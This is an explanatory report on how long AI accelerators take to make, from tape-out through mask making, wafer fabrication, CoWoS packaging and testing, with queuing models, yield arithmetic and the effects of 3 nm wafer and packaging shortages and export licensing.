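# Lead times from chip design to finished AI accelerator, and how packaging shortages and export licensing lengthen them

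## What happens between a frozen design and a finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators but do not own factories that make advanced chips. They send a finished layout to a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufactures chips for others, and rely on other suppliers for memory, packaging, testing and assembly. Tape-out is the point at which the layout is final and goes to the foundry. Lead time is how long a customer waits for delivery from a stated starting point, such as tape-out or an order. Published lead times for advanced chips range from eight weeks to several years, mostly because people measure different things.

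### The parts and who makes them

The buyer receives a package on a board, usually already inside a server. One or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, sit at the centre of the package. TSMC makes most of them. It dominates the 3-nanometre generation to which AI chips are now moving, according to *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, an April 2026 note from the market researcher TrendForce. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, sits next to the logic. Both rest on an interposer, a thin wiring layer that carries signals between logic and memory. The interposer rests on a substrate, a larger and coarser layer that connects the package to the board. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main substrate makers.

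Advanced packaging joins these pieces so that they work as one chip. The main process for AI accelerators is TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as SPIL and Amkor take some of the work that exceeds TSMC's capacity, and Intel offers an alternative that replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges. After packaging, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the servers.

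*How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) uses the example of Nvidia's H100, which has one processor die surrounded by six memory stacks. Newer designs hold far more dies. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) counts 12 logic dies in AMD's MI455X, along with the latest generation of HBM. Designers split the logic partly because a lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, so they have to join several dies if they want more silicon than that.

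Different companies make these parts in parallel, so the last part to arrive determines when the accelerator can be finished. A finished logic die is of little use without its memory or its substrate. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) warns investors that a shortage of a single component has held up sales of whole products and could do so again.

### The stages in order

The table lists the stages a new design goes through, from tape-out to delivery to the buyer. The last column shows whether each stage applies to every order or only to a new design.

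| Stage | What happens | Approximate duration | Who waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | The designer hands the final layout to the foundry. | A single date | New designs |
| Mask making | A mask shop makes the patterned plates that print each layer of the chip. | Several weeks | New designs |
| Wafer fabrication | The foundry builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. | 3–4 months | New designs and repeat orders |
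| Wafer test | Testers find and mark the faulty dies. | 2–4 weeks | New designs and repeat orders |
| Packaging and final test | The packager joins good dies to memory and substrate and checks the result. | 4–8 weeks for ordinary chips | New designs and repeat orders |
| Debugging and qualification | Engineers hunt for faults in the first samples, then run reliability and system tests. | Months, and more if the chip needs new masks | New designs |
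| Volume production | The foundry and packager repeat fabrication, packaging and testing in quantity. | About 5–6 months per batch | New designs and repeat orders |
| Server assembly | A contract manufacturer mounts the packages on boards and builds and tests the servers. | Weeks | New designs and repeat orders |
| Shipment | The servers travel to the data centre. | Days to weeks, longer if the export needs a licence | New designs and repeat orders |

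The fabrication figure comes from Wong and colleagues (May 2026). It agrees fairly well with a February 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association article, reposted by EMSNow, which put wafer fabrication at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The article added six weeks for packaging and testing, which gives the 20 to 26 weeks behind the volume-production row. The wafer testing entry comes from AnySilicon, a trade site. The packaging range comes from *Understanding Lead Times*, an undated guide from ECIA, a trade body for electronic components, and covers chips in general. CoWoS has more steps than ordinary chip packaging, so the range is better read as a minimum for accelerators. The entries for masks, server assembly and shipment are only orders of magnitude.

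The sum of the column is not the lead time, because some stages overlap and a new design goes through fabrication and packaging at least twice, first for a handful of samples and then for the product. If debugging finds a fault that needs new masks (a respin), the design goes through both again.

### Three different waits

The lead time for an accelerator can mean the time it takes to bring a new design to market, to get another batch of a chip already in production, or to build a new factory.

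A new design has to go through every stage in the table. Months of testing begin with the first working samples, known as first silicon, and the results are hard to predict. Wong and colleagues write that the first version rarely goes into production, and most design teams allow time for at least one correction.

For a repeat order, the masks exist and the debugging is over, so the buyer waits only for fabrication, packaging and assembly. The 2021 industry article put the time from order to delivery at up to 26 weeks, but it can be much less. ECIA points out that suppliers fill most orders faster than a full manufacturing cycle because they hold stock as finished chips at a distributor, half-processed wafers in the factory, or a "die bank" of completed wafers not yet cut up and packaged. An order that draws on a die bank waits only for packaging, final test and shipping. This helps accelerators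 less than most chips, because packaging is the step in shortest supply.

Lead times can also be much longer. In its annual report, Nvidia mentions "extended lead times of more than 12 months" for some of its supplies during shortages. The company builds products ahead of expected demand so that customers face only part of that delay.

Building new capacity takes longest. Accuris, a vendor of parts data, estimates that a modern wafer factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to volume production, including 18 to 24 months for the building alone. Extra capacity for substrates and packaging seems to come somewhat sooner. Chiang reports in *Japan's Ibiden channels US$3.3bn into IC substrate expansion for AI servers* that Ibiden is spreading its expansion for AI servers over three years from fiscal 2026. Nvidia has agreed billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging,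 testing and optical parts, and the added supply is due in 2027 to 2028, according to Uko (2026) in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Construction time isn't part of the wait for any single order, but it determines how long a shortage lasts. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, and TrendForce expects only a slight easing by 2027, even though TSMC plans to expand its CoWoS capacity by more than 60%.

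A customer facing a shortage cannot easily move its order to another foundry, because that would in effect mean designing the chip again. Each foundry has its own design rules and its own library of basic circuit blocks. According to Wong and colleagues, replacing that library causes more rework than any other step in the move.

A packaging shortage delays both new designs and repeat orders until new capacity arrives. An export licence applies to a particular sale, whether the chip is new or old. Masks, debugging and respins delay only new designs.

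### Where a figure starts and ends

In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, an accelerator that went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* compares this with the 18 to 24 months that the industry considers fast for the same stage on a chip of this class. Both figures cover only the work done before the foundry receives the design, so neither is the time to a usable product. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* reported that after tape-out Jalapeño was still in validation and early testing and had not yet been deployed in servers.

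Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks. Electrek, writing about Tesla's AI5 chip in April 2026, put the time from tape-out to volume production at 12 to 18 months, which would put volume production roughly nine to sixteen months after first silicon. AI5 is an automotive part, and chips for cars face longer reliability tests than chips for data centres, but the longer tests account for only about five weeks of that gap. Wong and colleagues put the usual stress test at 72 to 168 hours and the most demanding, for uses such as cars and aircraft, at up to 1,000 hours.

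Nvidia's Rubin generation of data-centre chips took at least eight months to go from working samples to production shipments, despite Nvidia's experience and no public sign of a serious fault. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call, the first silicon was back by then and engineers were bringing it up. Production shipments began in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, which opened on 27 July, according to its quarterly filing for July 2026.

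Wong and colleagues give two figures that do not quite fit, and they do not reconcile them. One passage puts wafer fabrication alone at three to four months, while another puts the whole period from tape-out to first silicon, which should also include making the masks, at 8 to 12 weeks. The shorter figure may apply to simpler chips, or to a small batch of samples in a lightly loaded factory. For a leading-edge accelerator, the longer figure looks safer.

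Other figures lack a clear start or end point. TrendForce writes that companies finalise most chip designs "one to three years in advance", presumably of volume production, though it does not say so. Nvidia's 12-month figure covers its own wait for suppliers, and the lead time quoted to a cloud company waiting for Nvidia may be quite different.

### A longer process or a longer queue

Cycle time is how long one unit takes to get through a production step, including the time it waits for a busy machine. According to ECIA, a factory needs on average 1 to 1.5 days for each layer of a chip, and waits between processing steps lengthen that time more than anything else. Customers can pay foundries for a "hot lot", a batch of wafers that gets priority over others, which Wong and colleagues estimate saves several weeks. That saving must come from shorter waits, since the machines run no faster for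 a hot lot.

Suppose a packaging line finishes 1,000 wafers a month and each wafer spends six weeks in it. If 3,000 wafers are already waiting, the next to arrive waits three months before its six weeks begin, so it comes out after four and a half months instead of one and a half. If new wafers then arrive 10% faster than the line can finish them, the backlog grows by 100 wafers a month, which adds about three days to the wait each month. Cutting arrivals back to 1,000 a month stops the backlog from growing, but the wait shortens only when the line can finish more wafers than arrive.

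SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, describes both kinds of delay in *From Latency to Reaction* (2025). It estimates that wafer-factory cycle times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, and attributes this to more complex processes and tighter quality control. Most of that delay comes from the longer process itself and would persist in a factory with idle machines. The size of the estimate is doubtful, because growth at that rate doubles cycle times in five years. An average of 12 weeks in early 2021 would have become about 24 by 2026, well above the three to four months that Wong and colleagues give. SEMI also describes a queue of half-finished wafers that builds up because CoWoS lines cannot take them.

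Delays in the general chip shortage of 2021 also came largely from queuing. The average wait for an order reached 18 weeks in May of that year, four weeks longer than the previous record, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Orders had exceeded capacity, and manufacturing had not slowed enough in a few months to explain the increase.

The distinction matters because the two have different remedies. In the short run, money does little to speed up a process that needs a hundred layers in sequence, but it can move one customer far up a queue at the expense of everybody behind. Manufacturers ration their output in a shortage, and ECIA notes that they favour some customers for contractual and strategic reasons. Nvidia has bought its place early, and its commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026. TrendForce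 contrasts it with Google, which also had strong demand but was late in securing critical components and ran short of material. Two companies with equally good designs and the same foundry can therefore face quite different lead times.

Export licensing also adds waiting time without changing the manufacturing process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that decides licences, may still be considering the application when the accelerator is finished, or when the order has only been placed. Reserving a slot at TSMC does not shorten that wait.

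## Making the masks and the wafers

At tape-out, the foundry receives a file that describes every shape on every layer of the chip, in the GDSII format or its newer counterpart, OASIS. By then, the designer must have shown that the shapes obey the foundry's rules and form the intended circuit. The rule manual for an advanced process can exceed 1,000 pages, according to Wong and colleagues.

Most of this checking happens before the lead time begins. Europractice's *TSMC RUN SCHEDULE 2026* (2025) gives some idea of how long the last part takes. Europractice gives universities and small companies access to foundries, and its schedule lists dates for prototype wafers that several customers share. For the 7-nanometre (nm) run of April 2026, customers had to submit a trial file by 11 March and the final file by 5 April, two days before tape-out. That left them about three and a half weeks to correct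 any problems found in the trial file.

### From the file to the first masks

The features on a chip are so small that light blurs them, rounding corners and shortening lines. The mask therefore carries an enlarged version of the layout that software has distorted in the opposite direction, so that the blurred image on the wafer is close to what the designer drew. The software also adds bars, too fine to print, that help the features beside them print cleanly. Engineers call this optical proximity correction.

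The correction takes a great deal of computing, with a heavy job needing 30 million hours or more of processor time, according to Tom's Hardware (2024). A foundry spreads this work over thousands of machines, so it is less clear how many days it takes. Nvidia, which sells software and chips for the purpose, says that masks that used to take two weeks to process can now be ready overnight. In 2024 it also reported joint tests with TSMC that ran 45 to nearly 60 times faster than before. Gains in everyday use look much smaller. Nvidia (2026) put TSMC's improvement at 20 to 50% in "cost effectiveness or cycle time". If all of that improvement were in cycle time, two weeks would shrink to between seven and eleven days.

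A mask shop then draws the corrected pattern on a coated plate with electron beams. Newer machines draw with many beams at once (about 260,000 at the Japanese mask maker DNP) and take roughly half a day per mask.

Checking a mask can take longer than writing it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a 2026 panel discussion, the lithographer Harry Levinson describes a cycle in which the shop inspects the mask, confirms that a suspected defect is real, repairs it and checks the repair. He considers this cycle the biggest technical bottleneck in mask making. Specialists surveyed in 2025, however, ranked mask writing as the top priority for investment in 2026, with inspection and repair close behind, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*.

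The finest layers of a leading-edge chip need masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which take longer to make. Glen Scheid, who runs mask operations at the memory maker Micron, said on the same 2026 panel that mask makers must find and map the flaws in a blank EUV plate before they can start work on an order, so that the pattern can avoid the flaws.

The best public figure for a mask shop's total turnaround time comes from a 2019 industry survey, summarised by Semiconductor Engineering, which found an average of 11 days for masks in the class from 7 nm to just under 11 nm. Fewer than one in 200 masks in the survey were EUV masks, so 11 days is probably too short for the hardest masks in a 3 nm set, even with faster writing machines. On a 2025 panel in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, one participant said delivery speed had become a bigger issue than cost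 for many customers.

TSMC's 5 nm process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. The foundry can start the first wafers once it has the masks for the bottom layers, because it will not reach the top wiring for another three months or so. The delay before the first wafer starts is therefore closer to the time for one mask than to the time for 81. Two weeks of computing and 11 days in the mask shop come to about three and a half weeks, and faster computing might reduce that to two and a half or three. If a mask for a higher layer is late, every wafer that reaches that layer must wait for it.

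### Why a wafer takes months

The factory builds the chip by repeating much the same steps for each layer. It deposits a thin film over the whole wafer and coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine prints the mask's pattern in the resist. After developing, the resist covers only the parts of the film that should stay, and an etching machine removes the exposed film. The factory then strips off the resist, cleans the wafer, often polishes it flat, and measures the result before starting the next layer. Some layers need different steps, for example firing atoms into the silicon instead of etching a film. Each layer sits on the one below, so the factory can't work on two layers of the same wafer at once.

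This gives a simple rule for estimating how long fabrication takes:

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per layer

Published values for the number of days per layer vary. ECIA's average was 1 to 1.5 days. jms_embedded, an engineer who reviewed the literature and posted the results on a chip industry forum, found mostly 1 to 2 days. The nearest firm figure for the number of layers in a 3 nm chip is the 81 masks of TSMC's 5 nm process. Using it for 3 nm is an assumption, and so is the 100 in the second row of the table, which represents a chip with more wiring layers.

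| Mask layers | At 1 day per layer | At 1.5 days per layer | At 2 days per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 (assumed equal to 5 nm) | 81 days | 122 days | 162 days |
| 100 (assumed) | 100 days | 150 days | 200 days |

A 3 nm chip may not need many more masks than a 5 nm chip, even though the original version of TSMC's 3 nm process had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number at 5 nm, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. One EUV exposure can replace two or three exposures with older light. Some designs needed more than 100 masks before EUV brought the count down, Aki Fujimura of the software company D2S recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. The number of masks also depends on the type of chip. Wong and colleagues count 10 layers of metal wiring in a cheap phone processor and 19 in a high-performance AI processor, and each extra layer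 needs its own masks.

The two-day column looks too slow for TSMC. In October 2021 SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the cycle time at 5 nm at about three months, or 1.1 days for each of the 81 layers. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication, or 1.1 to 1.5 days per layer. The 2021 article predicted that 3 nm would take much longer than 5 nm, based on a remark by C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, that production starting in the second half of 2022 would bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023 because the wafers took so long. The 3 nm process was not yet in production then, and TSMC has since released a revised version of it. About four months seems a reasonable estimate for a large accelerator die at 3 nm today, and five would not be surprising.

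The rule treats all layers as equal, but the fine layers near the transistors need more steps and more measuring than the coarse wiring at the top. The rule therefore works as an average over a whole wafer, though it is little help in predicting when a half-finished one will be done.

### Why most of the time is waiting

Machines work on a wafer for only a small part of those months. jms_embedded found that total cycle time is typically three to five times the processing time, which leaves 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer. Over 81 layers, that is 17 to 54 days. The rest of the time, the wafer waits in a queue, or in its carrier while a machine processes other wafers from the same batch. The exposure itself is short, since a fast lithography machine prints 300 wafers an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

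The link between queues and cycle time is an equation known as Little's law:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. At 160,000 a month and a cycle time of four months, the factories would hold 640,000 unfinished wafers. If TSMC started an extra 160,000 wafers without adding machines, output would stay the same, work in progress would rise to 800,000 wafers, and the cycle time would increase to five months.

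The waits also grow long before a factory is completely full. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman shows why. For a single machine,

average wait ≈ u / (1 − u) × (a² + s²) / 2 × t

Here u is the utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy, and t is the average time it needs for a job. a and s measure how irregular the intervals between arrivals and the processing times are, each as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If jobs arrived at equal intervals and all took the same time, a and s would be zero and no job would wait.

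The first term is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, at 85% utilisation and 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, at 95%. Other things equal, the wait is therefore about 3.4 times as long at 95%, although the machine does only 12% more work. For example, if a machine stops for an hour, jobs pile up, and it can clear them only with its spare capacity. Catching up takes about 5.7 hours at 85% utilisation and 19 hours at 95%, during which something else may well go wrong.

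The factor of 3.4 applies only to waiting time, and only at machines that are that busy, so a whole factory slows down by less. Even so, if wafers spend three times the pure processing time at a group of machines running at 85% utilisation, they would spend almost eight times at 95%. Typical ratios of three to five suggest that factories keep some slack at most machines, or work hard to keep arrivals and processing times regular. TSMC now uses Nvidia's chips to compute its production schedules, and Nvidia reports "notable improvements" in productivity without giving a number.

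Running a fab half empty would cut the waits much further, but it would be financially ruinous, because an EUV machine cost about $150 million in 2021 and its owner needs to keep it busy. An article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated likewise says that factories manage their cycle time rather than minimise it.

### Hot lots

A hot lot is a priority batch that goes to the front of the queue at each machine, which can save several weeks. An 81-layer wafer still needs 17 to 54 days of processing, however large the surcharge, and in practice a hot lot takes longer than that.

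Priority works only if few lots have it. If a machine is busy 95% of the time and its jobs arrive at random and last an hour on average, the average wait without priorities is 19 hours. If one job in twenty has priority, those jobs wait about an hour and the others wait about 20, only an hour longer than before. If half the jobs have priority, they wait just under two hours, but the other half wait 36. If every job has priority, the average wait is 19 hours again. The average across all jobs is the same in each case, because moving one job forward moves others back.

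Foundries do not publish their surcharges, and they offer more than one level of priority. Part of the price covers the disruption. The factory may keep a machine idle until the hot lot arrives, and the lots it delays leave gaps further down the line that it has to fill later. The lost output is expensive for a factory that sells every wafer it makes.

Customers mostly buy priority for the first wafers of a new design, so that their engineers can start debugging sooner. Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars, so almost any surcharge on a few carriers of samples is small by comparison. A company that buys a large share of a factory's output can't get priority for all of its volume production, because much of the queue consists of its own wafers.

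### Dates from a shared-wafer calendar

Foundries rarely publish how long they take for big customers, but they do publish dates for shared wafers, on which several customers put small designs and split the cost of the masks. The 22 October 2025 version of the Europractice schedule gives a tape-out date and an estimated shipment date for each of TSMC's shared runs in 2026.

| Process | Tape-out in 2026 | Estimated shipment | Interval |
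|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 14 April | 18 June | 65 days |
| 65 nm | 10 March | 22 May | 73 days |
| 28 nm | 3 February | 26 April | 82 days |
| 16 nm | 2 February | 1 May | 88 days |
| 7 nm | 7 April | 6 August | 121 days |

These intervals include mask making as well as fabrication, and they lengthen with each finer process, as the rule of layers times days would predict. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon, which is shorter than their own figure for fabrication alone. A 28 nm chip just fits within 12 weeks, but a 7 nm chip takes more than 17, even in a tiny quantity, so small batches alone don't explain the shorter figure. Priority might explain it, because a hot lot that saved five weeks would bring 17 weeks down to 12.

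The schedule for these prototypes has no 3 nm run. Its dates apply to orders of fewer than 200 dies, and Europractice warns that additional samples may take one to three weeks longer. An accelerator maker needs thousands of wafers, which come out of the factory over months. Europractice's customers can receive bare dies, but an accelerator die still has to go through advanced packaging. Even adding the small solder bumps that connect a die to its package takes four more days.

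Shared runs also have fixed dates. For the 7 nm run in April, customers had to reserve a place by 23 December, fifteen weeks before tape-out, and the schedule listed no other 7 nm run for the first half of the year. A designer who missed that run would have waited months longer for manufacturing to begin. A large company with its own mask set can tape out whenever it is ready, if the foundry has wafers for it.

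At 3 nm, the first masks take 2.5 to 3.5 weeks and fabrication takes 3 to 4 months. Without priority processing, the first finished wafers should therefore arrive roughly 3.5 to 5 months after tape-out. The 121 days at 7 nm fall in the lower half of that range, about as expected for an older process with an easier set of masks.

### How scarce 3 nm wafers are

All these durations start when the foundry accepts the job. In 2026 many customers could not get as many 3 nm wafers as they wanted. TechNode reported in June that TSMC could not meet demand even after raising its capacity, and that prices might rise 15% in the second half of the year. That month Wei called the year's growth "insane" and told reporters that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

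The shortage had not eased by autumn. In mid-September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3 nm wafers after taping out more AI chips. On 4 December, AMD head Lisa Su asked for more wafers in her speech at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona. *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」* (何, 2026) reported that Wei answered that he had none left to give, and asked what other customers would do if he gave everything to one. Broadcom, which designs custom accelerators for Google, OpenAI and others, also needed more wafers that week, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

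Wei was speaking to a friendly audience, and a supplier has no reason to play down demand for its product. He was also speaking about wafers in general, not only 3 nm. But reports from June, September and December and the expected price increases all support the same conclusion.

TrendForce attributes the 3 nm shortage partly to timing. AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, before the makers of high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nm in large numbers, so both groups needed the same wafers. Samsung and Intel were too far behind to meet much of the demand. TrendForce expected TSMC's new factories to raise worldwide 3 nm capacity above that of the 5 and 4 nm generation by the end of 2026.

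New capacity depends on machines as well as buildings. Wei joked in Arizona that the shortage was the fault of three equipment makers, ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). The 2021 SemiAnalysis article estimated that ten EUV machines could support about 15,000 3 nm wafers a month, less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity in mid-2026. Newer machines are faster, so the same output probably takes fewer of them today, but each increase in capacity still requires many.

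The shortage can make an accelerator designer wait before its wafers are started. Published cycle times don't include this wait because they are counted from the wafer start. Its length depends on how much capacity the company has reserved. Wong and colleagues describe designers who now give their suppliers forecasts of wafer, memory and packaging needs while they are still planning the chip. A company that has done this may be able to start its wafers as soon as the first masks arrive, but one that asks only at tape-out has to wait until TSMC adds capacity or another customer gives some up.

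## Packaging, testing and building the server

A finished wafer carries dozens of logic dies, some of them faulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it takes about ten weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, to get from a finished logic wafer to a shipped accelerator. Wafer testing and dicing take one to four of those weeks, and CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight, so the estimate includes almost no time for waiting in a queue.

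Epoch AI, a research group, chose these figures for a model of chip production, based partly on guides to electronic components in general. They are informed assumptions, and nobody outside TSMC can check them against its packaging lines. As expected, Epoch AI's range of 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and final test is two weeks longer at both ends than ECIA's range for ordinary chips. Even ordinary packages need hundreds of steps, according to Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages*.

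### From wafer to package

Testing starts while the dies are still on the wafer. A machine touches fine probes to each die's contacts, runs test patterns and records which dies fail. Large dies fail often, and Epoch AI estimates that only 50 to 85% of dies work on the most advanced processes. If 70% worked and the packager skipped this test, only 49% of packages with two logic dies would have two good ones. The test also passes some faulty dies, partly because it cannot run a die with its memory attached. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), a cost model for chips made of several dies, includes these wrongly passed dies in its yield estimates. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into dies and can chip or crack their edges.

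The foundry makes the interposers on separate wafers. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe the steps for CoWoS-S, the original version of CoWoS, whose interposer is a single piece of silicon. The foundry etches deep holes partway through a blank wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals between the dies above and the substrate below. The foundry then adds layers of copper wiring, followed by tiny copper pillars capped with solder. A gap in the copper or a broken wire can cut a connection. The interposer has no transistors, and the foundry can make it while the logic wafers are still in fabrication, so it need not add to the lead time.

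The packager now places the good logic dies and the memory stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder to form all the joints at once. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating the cost of such packages, separates two causes of failure at this step. A single bond can fail, which is more likely with more pins, or a whole die can be misaligned, which is more likely with more dies. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of memory, has 2,048 data connections, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E*. For 99.9% of stacks to bond without a fault, no more than about one connection in two million can fail, unless the design includes spares.

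Resin then fills the narrow gap under each die and hardens in another bake. It protects the joints from mechanical stress, but an air bubble leaves some of them unprotected. The packager encases the dies in more resin, polishes the top flat, then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper vias on the back. Silicon this thin cracks easily, and the resin can bend the wafer as it cures. Damage at this point is expensive because the wafer already carries all its logic and memory. A wafer holds about 16 of the largest CoWoS-S interposers, so breaking one can destroy that many sets of parts.

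The steps so far make up the "chip on wafer" part of the process. In the "on substrate" part, the packager adds larger solder bumps to the back of the interposer, cuts the wafer into separate modules and solders each module to a substrate. The substrate expands more than silicon when heated, which strains the bumps between them, especially in large packages.

The complete package then goes through several more tests. TVBS describes those at KYEC, a Taiwanese testing company that handles AI processors. A final test checks whether the package meets its specifications. Burn-in runs it at high temperature and raised voltage, so that weak units fail in the factory rather than after a few weeks in a data centre. A system-level test imitates conditions in a real server. Faults in the memory connections or in the wiring between dies may show up only at this stage, when the packager can no longer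 recover the other parts.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation takes three to four times as long to test as the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Doug Lefever, chief executive of the test-equipment maker Advantest (Tom's Hardware, *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper*). He attributes the increase to the dozens of tests each unit goes through on different machines. Lefever has an interest in the number because Advantest sells these machines, but a package with more dies clearly needs more testing. If a test takes three times as long, the packager needs three times as many machines to maintain its output, or packages will wait longer to be tested.

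### Why large accelerators use silicon bridges

TSMC's *CoWoS* gives the maximum size of a CoWoS-S interposer as about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. The factory has to print any interposer larger than one exposure in sections that line up exactly at the seams. A larger sheet of thin silicon is also more likely to bend or break.

The H100 fits comfortably within this limit. Its processor die measures 814 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints*, and each of its six memory stacks covers about 11 by 11 millimetres. The die and stacks together take up about 1,540 square millimetres. Blackwell has two processor dies and eight stacks. If each die is about as large as the H100's, the total is about 2,596 square millimetres, which leaves almost no room for the gaps between parts or for a larger successor.

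CoWoS-R avoids the limit by replacing the silicon with layers of copper wiring in a polymer. This organic interposer is somewhat flexible, so it absorbs part of the strain between the dies and the substrate. TSMC has made it in volume since 2023. Its drawback is coarser wiring, which matters because two processor dies that work as one chip need as many wires between them as possible. The lines and the gaps between them are each at least two micrometres wide, so one layer fits up to 250 wires along each millimetre of a die's edge. Silicon wiring has lines narrower than one micrometre and fits more than 500 if the gaps are equally narrow.

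CoWoS-L combines the two, using a mostly organic interposer with small silicon bridges embedded wherever two neighbouring dies need dense wiring. According to AnySilicon, the packager forms copper posts, places tested bridge dies between them, fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds wiring layers. Each bridge is small enough to print in one exposure, so the interposer can grow without needing a larger piece of silicon. TSMC has made CoWoS-L in volume since 2024, starting at 3.5 times the exposure area, just above the limit for CoWoS-S.

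The bridges create new problems because each has to line up with the dies on both sides, and the package now mixes materials that expand by different amounts. Blackwell was the first large product to use CoWoS-L, and its packaging yields were poor until Nvidia changed a mask in 2024. Epoch AI still assumes lower yields for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S, and a price of $17,000 per packaging wafer, compared with $12,000 for CoWoS-S.

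Larger interposers also waste more of a round wafer, because rectangles fit badly near the edge. TSMC is developing a successor called CoPoS that uses square panels instead (Chen, 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*).

### How one bad part wastes the others

Soldered and moulded parts are very hard to take apart, so a package that fails usually goes to scrap with everything in it. Suppose a package depends on n parts and joins, each of which works with probability y, and that they fail independently. Then

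package yield = yⁿ

An H100 has seven dies and memory stacks, seven joins connecting them to the interposer, the interposer, and one join to the substrate, so n is 16. Blackwell has ten dies and stacks, which raises n to 22. A package with 12 logic dies, as many as AMD's MI455X has, and 12 memory stacks would have an n of 50.

| Chance that each part or join works | n = 16 | n = 22 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
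| 99% | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 92% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Epoch AI puts actual CoWoS-S yields at 95 to 99%. For a package like the H100, that means each part or join works 99.7 to 99.9% of the time on average. At those rates, a package with 50 parts and joins would have a yield of 85 to 97%. A packager that moves to larger designs therefore has to raise these success rates to keep the same overall yield.

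The formula is only a rough guide. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, multiplies the yields of each stage for an ordinary chip but says the manufacturing flow for packages with several chips is too complex for this to work. Failures also tend to cluster. A warped interposer can spoil five joins in one package and none in the next, which wastes fewer packages than five faults spread across different packages. *YAP+* (2025) applies the same power rule to hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper directly without solder. In its simulations, each large die was harder to bond than a small one, but a system of fixed total area still had a slightly higher yield with a few large dies because it needed fewer bonds.

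Memory accounts for most of the money lost when a package fails. Spending on components for AI chips reached $52 billion in 2025. About three-fifths of that went to memory, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the four largest US designers bought about 90% of that year's $35 billion of HBM. Epoch AI attributes only 13 to 14% of the spending to the logic dies.

A low yield can also add months to the lead time. Say a company wants 1,000 accelerators, expects a yield of 95% and buys 1,053 sets of parts. If the yield turns out to be 85%, it gets 895 accelerators. Unless it has spare parts, it has to wait for new logic wafers and new memory before it can build the other 105.

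### Why the memory order comes first

HBM goes through its own wafer fabrication and packaging before it reaches the accelerator. A stack contains 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die, with through-silicon vias connecting the layers, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. Yields compound across the dies, so if each of the 13 dies in a 12-memory-die stack works and bonds properly 99% of the time, only 88% of stacks work. Memory makers or their contractors test each stack as a unit before sending it for CoWoS assembly, mkwsemiconductors notes in *Five Fun HBM Facts*.

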